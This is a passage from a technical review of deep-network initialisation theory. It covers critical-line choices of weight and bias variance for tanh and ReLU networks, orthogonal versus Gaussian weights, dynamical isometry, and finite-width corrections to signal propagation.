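At the end point, the size of the inputs takes over the role of q*, so signal size still has to be chosen. Larger inputs start the decay from a higher value and pass through more strongly curved layers. In Combette and colleagues' calculations for the sine function, large inputs lost much of their correlation, and inputs of unequal size lost more than inputs of equal size. The researchers conclude that the data must be normalised, but do not settle how much preservation to give up for nonlinearity.

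In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2026) use training results to identify the same region of the plane. They report that networks initialised at most points on the critical line train poorly, except where σb² is very small. One set of their MNIST runs used networks with 300 layers of 300 neurons, ten passes through the data and bias variances from zero to 0.0063.

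They explain this by how strongly the steady signal strength, √q*, responds to a change in weight variance. With zero bias variance, this response diverges as the weight variance falls towards one. With positive bias variance, the response has a finite peak, which stays near a weight variance of one while the critical line moves to larger weight variances as the bias variance grows. Ghavasieh and colleagues find that networks become trainable along these peaks and that the trainable region narrows as the peaks shrink. In networks with 300 layers and no biases, the smallest weight variance at which training succeeded approached one from above as the layers became wider.

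Compression explains the poor training at larger σb² at least as well as response does. At σb² = 0.0063, the critical q* is about 0.22 and κL over 300 layers is about 13, as high as at the line of uniformity in a 50-layer network. Both explanations predict better training at the end of the line, so results from that region cannot easily separate them.

### How much compression a network can afford

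The argument for the end point applies when q* is fixed and the depth grows without limit. A real network has a known number of layers, L, so its user can choose q* to keep the total compression moderate. We still need to determine how much compression is harmless.

Caesar measured this in finite tanh networks. Each test sent 128 pairs of inputs through the same random network, with starting decorrelations ε₀ spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1. A network that preserved similarities perfectly would make the final decorrelation ε_L an exact function of ε₀. In a real network, random differences caused by finite width scatter the points around a curve.

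Caesar fitted a cubic polynomial f to ln ε_L as a function of ln ε₀, treated the fitted curve as the signal and the scatter around it as noise, and calculated

I = ½ log₂(1 + Var f / Var(ln ε_L − f))

This is the capacity, in bits per pair, of a communication channel with that signal-to-noise ratio. It is only a proxy for the information the last layer carries about input similarity, because it assumes Gaussian noise. Polynomials of degree two to five gave nearly the same values.

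In networks with 40 layers, the transmitted information I did not depend on q* until q* reached about 0.1 to 0.3. Below that range, I equalled its value for a linear network of the same width, so small signals were not lost in the noise. This constant value followed ½ log₂(1 + 1.2N/L), where N is the width and L is the depth. At 40 layers it was 0.81 bits for 64 neurons per layer and 2.01 bits for 512. Critical ReLU networks of the same sizes transmitted 0.36 and 1.24 bits.

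Beyond the plateau, the information I fell because of compression. Caesar measures compression by γ, the decrease in the logarithmic range of decorrelations from input to output. At γ = 1, a thousandfold range shrinks to about 370-fold. The information began to fall at roughly this value, which corresponds to κL of about 2. Caesar calls γ = 1 the compression budget and recommends the largest q* that stays within it. For tanh, this q* is 0.31 at 32 layers and 0.14 at 96, and at large depths it falls as 1/√L.

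The measurement supports the upper limit on q* but not the advice to set q* at that limit, since the quantity I is just as high at any smaller q*. The reason to go up to the limit is the benefit of nonlinearity, which I does not measure. For evidence of that benefit, Caesar relies on training scans, in which accuracy was best for γ between 0.5 and 1.

The budget also depends on the range of decorrelations tested. Compression hardly affects a pair that starts at ε₀ = 0.001, so γ mostly reflects what happens to inputs at right angles. If all the pairs that matter in a data set have decorrelations between 0.1 and 0.5, the same network shrinks their range by only about half a nat (γ is measured in nats, and one nat is a factor of e).

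### How far the answers agree

All the arguments based on preserving similarities imply that q* should approach zero as depth grows. Caesar's rule approaches the end point as depth goes to infinity. For 300 layers, it gives a q* of about 0.07 and a bias variance of about 0.0004, which fits Ghavasieh and colleagues' finding that only very small bias variances train well at that depth. The line of uniformity does not depend on depth, but it is an upper limit, so it allows a smaller q*.

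The clearest conflict is over how much exceeding the budget harms a network. Bukva and colleagues compared critical points well to the right of Caesar's choice and found no difference in accuracy. In their 100-layer networks, γ is about 2.7 at q* = 0.57 and about 3.2 at the line of uniformity.

Width probably explains much of this. Compression brings different similarities closer together, which matters most when noise blurs them. This noise grows with L/N. Bukva and colleagues' networks were almost eight times as wide as they were deep. In Caesar's training scans, γ = 2.3 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in networks at least twice as wide as deep, and by six to eight points in networks no wider than they were deep. Training for up to 100 passes may also have hidden differences in speed.

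Rules based on training experience differ even more. For smooth activation functions, the value τ = 0.3 used by Zhang and colleagues gives κL = 0.15, less than a tenth of Caesar's budget, but their target correlation of 0.9 for leaky ReLU allows a γ of a little over 2, about twice the budget. Wide networks, at least, evidently train over a large range of compressions, so the number 2 is best treated as a sensible order of magnitude.

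### A 50-layer tanh network

Suppose a tanh network has 50 layers, each much wider than 50 neurons. Solving γ = 1 with the full correlation map gives κL of about 2.2, so κ should be about 0.044. Trying a few values of q* shows that 0.22 fits. The averages there are V = 0.1581 and P = 0.7386, which give

σw² = 1/0.7386 = 1.354 and σb² = 0.220 − 0.1581/0.7386 = 0.006

The variance map has a slope of 0.72, so the signal size is stable, and deviations from it shrink by a factor of e in about three layers. For standardised data with d components, a first-layer weight variance of 0.214/d starts the signal at its stable value of 0.22. With 512 neurons per layer, the standard deviations are 0.051 for the hidden weights and 0.078 for the biases.

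The next table shows what this network does to the angle between two inputs.

| Starting angle | Angle at layer 50 |
|---|---|
| 90° | 51° |
| 60° | 42° |
| 26° | 23° |
| 5° | 5° |

At the point used in earlier examples, q* = 0.57, the pair at 60 degrees would end up about 27 degrees apart.

Although the bias variance is small, setting the biases to zero, as many programs do by default, would move the network off the critical line. With σw² = 1.354 and no biases, the signal settles at about 0.20 and χ1 rises to 1.025. Over 50 layers, small squared distances and squared gradients would grow more than threefold. Using zero biases without this growth requires lowering the weight variance towards one as well.

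In Caesar's scans, networks trained best with γ between 0.5 and 1, which corresponds to q* between about 0.13 and 0.22 at this depth. No evidence supports 0.22 as the exact optimum. A narrow network is a reason to choose the lower end of this range, because its noise makes compression more harmful. A wide network would probably train even at q* = 0.57.

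## Gaussian or orthogonal weights

σw² and σb² set the variances of the weights and biases, but not how the weights in a layer relate to one another. The weights can be independent Gaussian draws, as in all the calculations so far, or they can form a scaled orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input and multiplies every length by the same factor. In a wide network, both choices give the same q* and χ1, but a Gaussian matrix stretches some directions more than others.

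The condition χ1 = 1 constrains only an average over directions. For example, a layer acting on a plane might multiply squared lengths by 1.5 along one axis and by 0.5 along the other. The mean of the two factors is one, but the squared area is multiplied by their product, 0.75, so the area falls to 87 per cent. If ten such layers are stacked with a random rotation before each, the expected squared length of any vector is unchanged, but the area falls to 24 per cent because rotations preserve area. After 50 layers, less than a thousandth of the area remains, and a small disc has become a long, thin ellipse. Positive factors with a mean of one have a product below one unless they are all equal.

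In a network, these factors are the squared singular values of the Jacobian, which are the squared stretches along a set of perpendicular directions. Their mean after L layers is χ1ᴸ, while their product determines how N-dimensional volume changes. For a single linear layer with Gaussian weights and σw² = 1, the squared singular values range from 0 to 4. Their mean is 1, but their geometric mean is 1/e, or about 0.37.

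A wide network distorts a data manifold with few dimensions less, because each of the manifold's tangent directions is a mixture of many singular directions, so its squared stretch is close to the average. Some unevenness remains at finite width. For a random direction, the variance of the squared stretch is 2/(N+2) times the variance of the squared singular values. A network at χ1 = 1 therefore distorts the data more when its squared singular values are more spread out.

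### Dynamical isometry

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli proposed a stricter condition called dynamical isometry, which requires every singular value of the input-to-output Jacobian to be close to one. The backward pass through such a network approximately preserves the lengths of error vectors and the angles between them.

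A linear network meets the condition exactly if its weight matrices are orthogonal, since a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. Saxe and colleagues found that the number of passes through the data needed to train a linear network depended on its depth with Gaussian weights but not with orthogonal ones. In nonlinear networks, however, switching to orthogonal weights had given mixed results. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) explained why by calculating the spectrum, which is the whole distribution of singular values, for nonlinear networks.

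### Computing the spectrum

The Jacobian of L layers is a product of 2L matrices, since each layer contributes its weight matrix W and a diagonal matrix D of its neurons' slopes φ'(h). The spectrum of a product usually depends on how the singular directions of the factors line up. In a wide random network these directions are random relative to one another, a property called freeness, so the spectra of the factors alone determine the spectrum of the product. Pennington and colleagues assumed freeness, and Combette and colleagues cite later proofs of it for both Gaussian and orthogonal weights.

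Free probability, the theory of free matrices, assigns each spectrum a function S(z), the S-transform, built from the averages of the powers of the squared singular values. The S-transform of a product of free matrices is the product of their S-transforms. We therefore compute S for W and for D, multiply the two, raise the result to the power L and convert it back into a spectrum. The last step usually needs a computer.

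The width of the spectrum can be found by hand. For small z,

S(z) ≈ (1 − v z)/m

where m is the mean of the squared singular values and v is their relative variance, meaning their variance divided by m². Multiplying two such expressions adds their values of v. At χ1 = 1, the squared singular values of the whole Jacobian therefore have mean one and variance

L (v_W + v_φ), with v_φ = E[φ'⁴]/E[φ'²]² − 1

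Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli derive this formula for general activation functions in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks* (2018). The weight matrix contributes v_W = 1 if it is Gaussian and v_W = 0 if it is orthogonal. The activation function contributes v_φ, which measures how much the squared slope differs between neurons.

The next table applies the formula to networks with 50 layers.

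| Activation function | Variance, Gaussian weights | Variance, orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50 | 0 |
| tanh, q* = 0.05 | 51 | 0.7 |
| tanh, q* = 0.22 | 56 | 5.8 |
| tanh, q* = 0.57 | 67 | 17 |
| ReLU | 100 | 50 |

With 512 neurons per layer and q* = 0.22, the squared stretch of a random direction has a standard deviation of about 47 per cent for Gaussian weights and 15 per cent for orthogonal ones.

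### Why tanh can come close and ReLU cannot

With Gaussian weights, the variance of the squared singular values is at least L in a network of L layers, whatever the activation function, because each weight matrix adds one. The largest squared singular value also grows with depth. For a linear Gaussian network, Pennington and colleagues give it as (L+1)ᴸ⁺¹/Lᴸ, which is about 137 for 50 layers, while the smallest is zero.

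With orthogonal weights, only v_φ remains. For tanh, v_φ falls as the signal gets smaller, because most neurons then operate where the slope is close to one. For small q*, v_φ is about 8q*², so the variance stays fixed with depth if q* shrinks as 1/√L.

ReLU's slope is zero at half the neurons and one at the other half, whatever the signal size, so v_φ is always one. At a given input, each layer erases half the directions and must double the squared length of the rest to preserve the average squared length. Orthogonal weights halve the variance of a ReLU network, but it still grows with depth, and the resulting spectrum resembles that of a linear network with Gaussian weights.

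Pennington and colleagues (2018) also show that if q* shrinks with depth to hold the variance constant, the whole spectrum approaches a limiting shape that depends only on how the slopes are distributed. For a variance of 1/4 and a smooth function such as erf, all singular values end up between 0.57 and 1.56. For hard tanh at the same variance, three quarters of the singular values equal 1.13 in the limit and the others lie between 0 and 0.82, so the network shrinks some of the directions that hard tanh clips almost to zero. A ReLU shifted so that its kink is at −½ has the same limit as hard tanh, so the obstacle for ordinary ReLU is that its kink is at zero.

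A variance of 1/4 over 50 layers requires a q* of about 0.03 for tanh, with σw² = 1.054 and σb² near 0.00003. This is far stricter than Caesar's compression budget, because κL is about 0.07 at this q* and the budget allows about 2. Under both rules q* shrinks as 1/√L, since v_φ is about 4κ for small signals, but the variance rule starts the network closer to linear. Pennington and colleagues found in their training runs that a small but nonzero q* worked better than perfect isometry.

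A wide spectrum can slow training by limiting the step size. *Information Geometry of Orthogonal Initializations and Training* (Sokół and Park, 2018) uses the largest squared singular value of the Jacobian to bound the top eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters. Gradient descent must take smaller steps where this curvature is high. The bound is only part of the explanation, because Sokół and Park also observed that highly isometric networks did worse despite their very small initial curvature.

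### Infinite depth

The variance formula assumes that the signal has the same size in every layer, but at the end of the critical line, which is (1, 0) for tanh, the mean squared signal q decays as 1/(2ℓ). For small h, the squared slope of tanh is about 1 − 2h², so layer ℓ multiplies squared lengths by about 1 − 2q = 1 − 1/ℓ = (ℓ−1)/ℓ on average. In the product over layers, each numerator cancels the previous denominator, so the mean squared singular value falls as 1/L.

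Combette and colleagues derive this decay and conclude that orthogonal weights cannot produce dynamical isometry at infinite depth. However, orthogonal weights keep the standard deviation of the squared singular values in proportion to their mean. Layer ℓ adds about 2/ℓ² to the relative variance, and the sum of these terms converges. For tanh with standardised inputs, the sum is roughly 1.4, most of it from the first few layers, so the standard deviation levels off at about 1.2 times the mean. With Gaussian weights, this ratio grows as √L and reaches about 10 after 100 layers.

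In sine networks with 256 neurons per layer and 256 layers, Combette and colleagues found the predicted 1/ℓ decay with both Gaussian and orthogonal weights. The prediction stayed accurate for orthogonal weights at every depth they measured, but became inaccurate for Gaussian weights once the depth was comparable to the width. In a wider Gaussian network, the smallest singular values approached the limits of machine precision within 64 layers.

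The 2017 result is compatible with this because some pair of weight and bias variances gives isometry at any given finite depth, even though no single pair does so at all depths. Pennington and colleagues fix the depth first and then choose a small positive q*, which a small bias variance holds steady. The squared singular values then have mean one, and a small enough q* keeps their variance below any target. Combette and colleagues fix the weight and bias variances first and then let the depth grow. If q* is positive, the variance of the squared singular values eventually becomes large, and if q* is zero, their mean decays.

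The decay at the end point is also less harmful than it sounds, because the correlations between inputs survive and the neural tangent kernel does not decay. This kernel, which governs training in very wide networks, contains the inner products between the parameter gradients for pairs of inputs. Layer ℓ contributes its signal size, about 1/(2ℓ), times the squared stretch from layer ℓ to the output, about ℓ/L. The product is about 1/(2L) for every layer, so the L contributions sum to a finite kernel. Combette and colleagues prove that, at infinite depth, the kernel is proportional to the matrix of correlations between the network's outputs.

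### Less noise between random networks

Two networks drawn with the same variances differ by chance, and with Gaussian weights these differences grow with depth. In a linear Gaussian network with n neurons per layer, each layer adds about 2/n to the relative variance of the signal size. After 100 layers of 1,000 neurons, the signal size differs between networks by about 45 per cent. Orthogonal weights eliminate this variation because every layer preserves the signal's length exactly.

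Day, Kahn and Roberts (2025) extend this comparison to nonlinear networks in *Feature learning and generalization in deep networks with orthogonal weights*. They show that for tanh at the end of the critical line, orthogonal weights stop these fluctuations from growing with depth, to leading order in 1/n. For ReLU, the fluctuations still grow in proportion to L/n. In simulations with tanh, the fluctuations of the neural tangent kernel levelled off after about 20 layers. They saw a benefit in training only when the depth was comparable to the width.

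Combette and colleagues trace the noise to the weight matrix and the activation function. A weight matrix changes the length of a signal at random unless the matrix is orthogonal. The activation function adds noise because an average over N neurons never quite equals the Gaussian average in the theory. This second kind of noise fades at the end of the critical line, because the signal shrinks and tanh becomes almost linear. A ReLU layer never becomes more linear, so its noise keeps accumulating.

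On the rest of the tanh line, the second source is small but does not fade. At q* = 0.22, a layer with orthogonal weights adds about a tenth as much variance to the squared stretch of a random direction as a layer with Gaussian weights. The typical stretch also shifts downward by order 1/N per layer, and this shift is smaller with orthogonal weights for the same reason.

Combette and colleagues passed a torus of inputs through critical sine networks with 512 neurons per layer and projected each layer's output onto three dimensions. The torus kept its shape well with orthogonal weights, but Gaussian weights distorted it more as depth increased. They estimate that the relative error in a correlation is of order √(ℓ/N) at layer ℓ for Gaussian weights, and of order 1/√N at any depth for orthogonal weights.

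### Drawing the matrices

Orthogonal weights use the same critical variances as Gaussian ones. For a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, the procedure is as follows.

1. Fill a matrix A with independent standard Gaussian numbers. Give it as many rows as the larger of n_in and n_out, and as many columns as the smaller.
2. Compute the QR decomposition A = QR, in which Q has perpendicular columns of length one and R is upper triangular.
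3. Multiply each column of Q by the sign of the matching diagonal entry of R. This makes the draw uniform over all such matrices, whatever sign convention the software uses.
4. Transpose Q if n_in is larger than n_out, so that the result has n_out rows.
5. Multiply by σw if n_out is at most n_in, and by σw √(n_out/n_in) if it is larger.

The entries of Q already have a variance of one over the larger dimension, so dividing σw by √n_in again would make the weights too small. For the 50-layer tanh network with 512 neurons per layer and σw² = 1.354, the factor multiplying Q is 1.164, and the weights have a standard deviation of 0.051, the same as in a Gaussian draw. Software libraries usually call this factor the gain. Their orthogonal initialisers typically omit the correction for widening layers in step 5, and without it a layer that doubles the width halves the weights' contribution to the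 signal size. A layer that narrows the network cannot be an isometry, because it maps n_in − n_out directions to zero.

The QR decomposition of an N × N matrix takes a number of operations proportional to N³, about as many as one training step for the same layer on a batch of N/2 examples, and it happens only once. This is negligible next to the computation in a normal training run, although *Optimized Weight Initialization on the Stiefel Manifold for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2025) describes exact orthogonal matrices as computationally demanding to generate.

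Convolutional layers need a different construction, called delta-orthogonal initialisation. It sets every entry of the kernel to zero except at the central position, where it places a scaled orthogonal matrix that acts on the channels. The numbers of input and output channels take the place of n_in and n_out. The convolution as a whole then preserves lengths. A common shortcut, reshaping the kernel into a matrix and making that matrix orthogonal, does not achieve this because neighbouring patches of an image overlap. Xiao and colleagues used delta-orthogonal initialisation in 2018 to train a convolutional network of 10,000 layers. At the start, such a network processes each position in the image separately, and it has to learn to combine neighbouring positions.

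### Orthogonal weights adapted to ReLU

ReLU networks fail to reach isometry because drawing weights with mean zero leaves half the neurons off. Lee and colleagues drop the mean-zero assumption and search the Stiefel manifold, the set of matrices with perpendicular rows of length one, for the weight matrices with the largest sum of entries. The solutions are exactly the matrices that map the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in the input to the same direction in the output.

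The method for drawing such a weight matrix starts with two matrices, one with n_out rows and the other with n_in rows. Both have n_out columns. The first column of each is all ones, scaled to unit length, and the remaining entries are Gaussian. After a QR decomposition of each matrix and the sign correction, the first orthogonal factor is multiplied by the transpose of the second. A faster version needs only one decomposition. The method requires that layers never get wider with depth.

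ReLU outputs are never negative, so their mean is positive, and these matrices pass that mean on to the next layer. Pre-activations therefore become more positive with depth, and ReLU sets fewer of them to zero. For inputs with mean zero and layers of equal width, the formulas of Lee and colleagues imply that half the neurons output zero in the first layer, a quarter in the second and about 7 per cent in the fifth. Deeper layers are close to linear, so gradients pass through them with little loss.

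This solves the gradient problem but shrinks the angles between inputs. All inputs acquire the same positive mean, which makes up a growing share of every signal, so the cosine similarity between any two inputs rises with depth. The differences between inputs also shrink in the first few layers, where ReLU still removes much of the signal.

In 100-layer ReLU networks on MNIST, the method reached 96.6 per cent accuracy, against 92.5 for He initialisation and 63 for ordinary orthogonal weights. The last comparison is probably weak evidence about orthogonality, because Lee and colleagues define orthogonal weights without the factor √2 that ReLU needs, so the signal size halves in every layer.

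## Correcting for finite width

A tanh network with 64 neurons per layer can be initialised exactly on the critical line and still lose most of a small distance. At a bias variance of 0.05, χ1 = 1 requires a weight variance of 1.761, and Caesar calculates that 100 layers with these variances typically shrink small squared distances 14-fold. The condition χ1 = 1 fixes only the average factor by which a layer multiplies a small squared distance. In a layer of finite width, the actual factor varies randomly around that average.

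Suppose that each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. Averaged over many networks, the squared distance keeps its initial value. But in a typical network the two factors occur about equally often, so the squared distance shrinks by about one per cent every two layers (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99), and after 100 layers about 61 per cent of it is left. The mean is preserved only because the squared distance grows a lot in a few networks. With 60 factors of 1.1 and 40 of 0.9, for example, it grows 4.5-fold. The typical result is therefore a better guide than the mean for someone who trains a single network.

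### The distance as a random walk

Factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the logarithm of the distance takes one random step per layer. Let D be the mean squared difference per neuron between two nearby inputs, and write the difference at neuron j as √D ηⱼ, where ηⱼ is a standard Gaussian. One layer then changes ln D by

s = ln σw² + ln[(1/N) Σⱼ φ'(hⱼ)² ηⱼ²]

In an infinitely wide layer, the average in the bracket equals P = E[φ'²], and every step equals ln χ1. With N neurons the average is P(1 + e), where e is a random error with mean zero and variance (3P₄/P² − 1)/N, and P₄ = E[φ'⁴]. The logarithm curves downwards, so ln(1 + e) is about e − e²/2, and its mean is minus half the variance of e. The average step, or drift, is therefore

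ln χ1 + a₁/N, with a₁ ≈ −½(3P₄/P² − 1)

This gives a₁ = −1 for a linear network, −5/2 for ReLU, and about −1.5 for tanh at a bias variance of 0.05. Caesar adds smaller terms because the signal size fluctuates and the difference between the inputs becomes partly aligned with the signal. Together, these terms bring a₁ to −1.68.

Each layer's step also has a variance of b₁/N, where b₁ is about 4 for this tanh network. After L layers on the critical line, ln D has therefore moved by a₁L/N on average, with a variance of b₁L/N. This mean and variance depend on depth and width only through L/N, so a network with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons accumulates about as much drift and noise as one with 10 layers of 100.

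Caesar tested the formulas by sampling the pre-activations of two inputs layer by layer. For Gaussian weights, this gives exact results without any weight matrices. At widths of 64 and 256, the measured drift was within about two per cent of the prediction. The formulas hold only when the signal size settles in far fewer than N layers, so they fail for very narrow networks near the end of the line. At width 16 and q* = 0.02, the predicted a₁ was −1.02 and the measured value was −0.64.

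### Lengths in ReLU networks

For ReLU, the random factors have a known distribution. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, used it to calculate how much a network with He initialisation changes the length of a curve of inputs. If the input has n₀ components, the output n_L and the hidden layers n₁ to n_{L−1} neurons, the expected ratio of output length to input length is about

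√(n_L/n₀) exp(−(5/8) Σ 1/n_ℓ)

where the sum runs over the hidden layers. A constant close to one, which depends only on n_L, multiplies this expression.

The number 5/8 comes from the variance of a single layer's factor. A ReLU neuron is active with probability one half, and the layer multiplies the squared length of its input by 2/n times a sum of squared Gaussians, one for each active neuron. This factor has mean one and variance 5/n, of which 4/n comes from the Gaussians and 1/n from the random number of active neurons. Its square root has a mean of about 1 − 5/(8n), and its logarithm has a mean of about −5/(2n).

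Whether a network preserves length therefore depends on what one averages. In a network with 100 layers of width 100 and equal input and output dimensions, the mean squared length of a short piece of curve stays at one, but its mean length falls to 0.54 and its typical length to 0.29.

In simulations with 500 random networks per architecture, Hanin and colleagues found that the mean length closely followed their formula and fell faster in narrower networks. They also proved that the variance of the length ratio is at most n_L/n₀ at any depth.

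These results contradict a 2017 paper by Raghu and colleagues, which claimed that random ReLU networks lengthen curves exponentially with depth. Hanin and colleagues trace the claim partly to a typographical error. The paper proved a lower bound on the expected length that is multiplied by σw√n/(2√n + 1) at each layer, but the published statement omitted the 2. For He initialisation and width 100, the correct factor is 0.67 and the published one is 1.29, so a bound that shrinks with depth appeared to grow. A lower bound also cannot show how long curves usually become. Length does grow exponentially if the weights are larger than He initialisation makes them, because multiplying every weight and bias by a constant C multiplies the length by Cᴸ in any ReLU network.

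### Volumes shrink much faster

At infinite width, a network with χ1 = 1 preserves the volume of a data manifold as well as its lengths. At finite width, volume suffers much more. Hanin and colleagues prove that for a d-dimensional manifold, the square of the mean volume ratio is at most

(n_L/n₀)ᵈ exp(−(d(d−1)/2) Σ 1/n_ℓ)

where the sum now includes the output layer. For d = 10 the coefficient d(d−1)/2 is 45. With equal input and output dimensions and 100 layers of width 100, the sum equals one. The squared mean is then at most e⁻⁴⁵, and the mean volume is at most e^(−22.5), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the original.

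Most of this loss comes from changes in the angles between edges. If ten perpendicular edges each shrank to 0.54 of its length and stayed perpendicular, about 0.2 per cent of the volume would remain. But a random layer maps perpendicular directions to directions that lean slightly towards one another, and the overlapping parts add no volume. In the bound, the jth direction loses a share (j−1)/n of its squared length to overlap with the earlier ones, and over d directions these shares add up to d(d−1)/(2n).

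The typical volume is again smaller than the mean. The distribution behind the theorem implies that the logarithm of a small d-dimensional patch's squared volume falls by about (5d/2 + d(d−1))/n per layer. In the ten-dimensional example, the typical volume is of order 10⁻²⁵ or less. For d = 2, the formula gives 7/n, of which 5/n comes from the shrinking of the two signals. The remaining 2/n matches the rate at which Jakub and Nica found that finite width closes the angle between two inputs.

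No single weight variance preserves both typical lengths and typical volumes. In layers of width n, preserving typical lengths requires raising ln σw² by 2.5/n, while preserving typical ten-dimensional volumes requires raising it by 11.5/n, which makes lengths grow. The difference between these corrections shrinks only as the layers get wider. To keep the bound on the mean d-dimensional volume above 1/e, the width must be at least d(d−1)/4 times the depth, which is 2,250 neurons for ten dimensions and 100 layers.

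### Does the critical line move?

If the critical line is where a network preserves small distances, the negative drift suggests that finite width moves the line towards larger weights, but researchers have disagreed about this. In *The edge of chaos*, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022) tested the idea with methods from quantum field theory, expanding the statistics of a random network in powers of depth over width. They found corrections to the depth over which correlations survive, but no change in the location of the critical point. They warned that this conclusion should be "regarded with skepticism", because their expansion is valid only in part of the ordered phase, and that part shrinks as the network approaches the transition.

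Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in simulations, reported in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*. They measured the growth rate of small differences in tanh networks over 100,000 layers. In the narrowest networks the rate was negative at every weight variance they tried, so these networks had no chaotic phase in that range. As the width increased, the rate became positive at large weight variances, and at width 50 it was already close to the infinite-width prediction.

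Tamai and colleagues did not calculate a shifted line. They kept the infinite-width critical point and described the effect of finite width as an extra loss of decorrelation in each layer:

ε → ε − κε² − (μ/N)ε

They averaged ε over 10,000 networks at each of several widths from 50 to 400 and plotted Nε against depth divided by N, a method physicists call finite-size scaling. All the results fell on one curve, which the equation fitted with μ = 0.66. The compression term, κε², dominates at first, but once ε falls below μ/(κN), the last term is larger and ε shrinks exponentially. Points on the critical line with a larger κ also had a larger μ, so a more nonlinear network needs wider layers.

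From this fit they recommend a width of at least μL, but this minimum is too narrow for a typical network. At that width L/N is 1.5, and by Caesar's formula the typical squared distance between nearby inputs has shrunk to less than a tenth of its initial value.

Caesar explains the disagreement by separating the typical network from the average over networks. The typical squared distance D changes as exp(a₁L/N) on the infinite-width critical line. If ln D is roughly Gaussian, the mean of D changes as exp((a₁ + b₁/2)L/N), because the mean is dominated by networks in which the distance grows. For tanh at a bias variance of 0.05, a₁ is −1.68 and a₁ + b₁/2 is +0.32, so the typical distance shrinks while the mean grows. Preserving the typical distance requires larger weights than infinite-width theory gives, and preserving the mean requires smaller ones.

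Tamai and colleagues also averaged the decorrelation, but their mean shrinks because their inputs were not close together. Compression acts most strongly on large distances, so it limits the distances in the rare networks that would otherwise raise the mean. The fitted μ therefore reflects both effects and is not an estimate of a₁.

As for the field-theory result, Caesar points out that a shift of order 1/N changes the distance after ℓ layers by a factor e^(cℓ/N), where c is a constant. When ℓ/N is small, this factor is close to 1 + cℓ/N, which looks like a small correction at a fixed critical point. The shift becomes visible only when the depth is comparable to the width, where the expansion fails. This reconciliation is plausible, but the field-theory result does not test it directly, because Grosvenor and Jefferson calculated the correlations of a single input's signal across layers, not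 the distance between two inputs.

### The size of the shift

The typical distance stays constant when ln χ1 = −a₁/N. If the bias variance remains fixed, the weight variance has to rise by

−a₁ / (N × the rate at which ln χ1 grows with σw²)

This rate is small for tanh because larger weights also enlarge the signal, which pushes more neurons onto the flat parts of tanh and lowers E[φ'²]. At a bias variance of 0.05, the shift is 7.9/N, or 0.12 for 64 neurons. Caesar's simulations gave 0.14 at that width and agreed with the formula within their statistical error at widths of 256 neurons or more.

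Without biases, the shift is larger and decreases only as 1/√N, because near σw² = 1 the logarithm of χ1 grows as the square of σw² − 1. A tanh network without biases needs a weight variance of 1.31 at a width of 64 neurons and 1.13 at 256. This is consistent with Ghavasieh and colleagues' networks, in which the smallest trainable weight variance fell towards one as width increased.

Caesar tested the effect of the shift by sending random gradients backwards through tanh networks with 64 neurons per layer and a bias variance of 0.05. At 96 layers below the output, the median squared gradient was 0.08 times its value at the output on the infinite-width critical line, and 0.83 times on the corrected line. The mean on the infinite-width line was 1.6 times its output value, so averaging squared gradients over many random networks would have hidden the shrinkage in the median.

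### The corrected variances

Moving the weight variance at fixed bias has a side effect. At 64 neurons it raises the steady signal size in this example from 0.57 to about 0.65, which makes the network more nonlinear and increases compression. Caesar's recipe keeps q* at its chosen value and adjusts both variances:

σw² = e^(−a₁/N)/P and σb² = q* − σw² V

where V = E[φ²] as before. For q* = 0.57 and N = 64, this gives σw² = 1.808 and σb² = 0.036 instead of 1.761 and 0.050. The next table lists Caesar's constants for tanh at the points on the critical line used earlier.

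| q* | a₁, Gaussian weights | b₁, Gaussian weights | a₁, orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.06 | 3.74 | −0.02 |
| 0.15 | −1.21 | 3.60 | −0.11 |
| 0.40 | −1.51 | 3.78 | −0.35 |
| 0.57 | −1.68 | 3.99 | −0.51 |
| 1.00 | −2.05 | 4.56 | −0.86 |

Orthogonal weights need a much smaller correction because only the activation function makes the distance fluctuate. For q* of 0.15 or more, the measured drift with orthogonal weights was 13 to 18 per cent weaker than the values in the last column. Caesar could not explain this discrepancy. Weights drawn from a uniform distribution, as in PyTorch's default, change a₁ for tanh by an amount that nobody has calculated.

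For the 50-layer tanh network with q* = 0.22, the infinite-width variances were 1.354 and 0.006. Interpolating in the table gives a₁ ≈ −1.30 and b₁ ≈ 3.6, and so the values below. The last column shows the factor by which a network's squared gradient commonly differs from the median, in either direction (one standard deviation of its logarithm).

| Width | Corrected σw² | Corrected σb² | Median squared gradient after 50 layers, uncorrected | Variation around the median |
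|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.382 | 0.0016 | 0.36 | 5-fold |
| 128 | 1.368 | 0.0038 | 0.60 | 3-fold |
| 256 | 1.361 | 0.0049 | 0.78 | 2.3-fold |
| 512 | 1.357 | 0.0054 | 0.88 | 1.8-fold |

Below about 47 neurons, the formula would require a negative bias variance. Caesar then sets the biases to zero and uses the zero-bias weight variance for that width, which results in a larger q*. In a network much deeper than it is wide, the compression then exceeds the budget. For example, with 96 layers of 32 neurons, the zero-bias point compresses the range of similarities by 1.9 nats, almost twice the budget.

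### Lyapunov initialisation for leaky ReLU

Leaky ReLU has no steady signal size to maintain, so it needs only a corrected weight variance. In *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026) derive this variance exactly for any width. They prove that in a leaky ReLU network without biases, the logarithm of the signal's length, divided by the number of layers, converges to a fixed number λ, the Lyapunov exponent. The signal typically vanishes if λ is negative and explodes if it is positive. Lyapunov initialisation sets the weight variance so that λ = 0.

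For Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, N neurons per layer and a negative slope α, the exponent is λ = ln σ + I, where

I = ∫₀^∞ [e⁻ᵗ − 2⁻ᴺ((1+2t)^(−1/2) + (1+2α²t)^(−1/2))ᴺ] / (2t) dt

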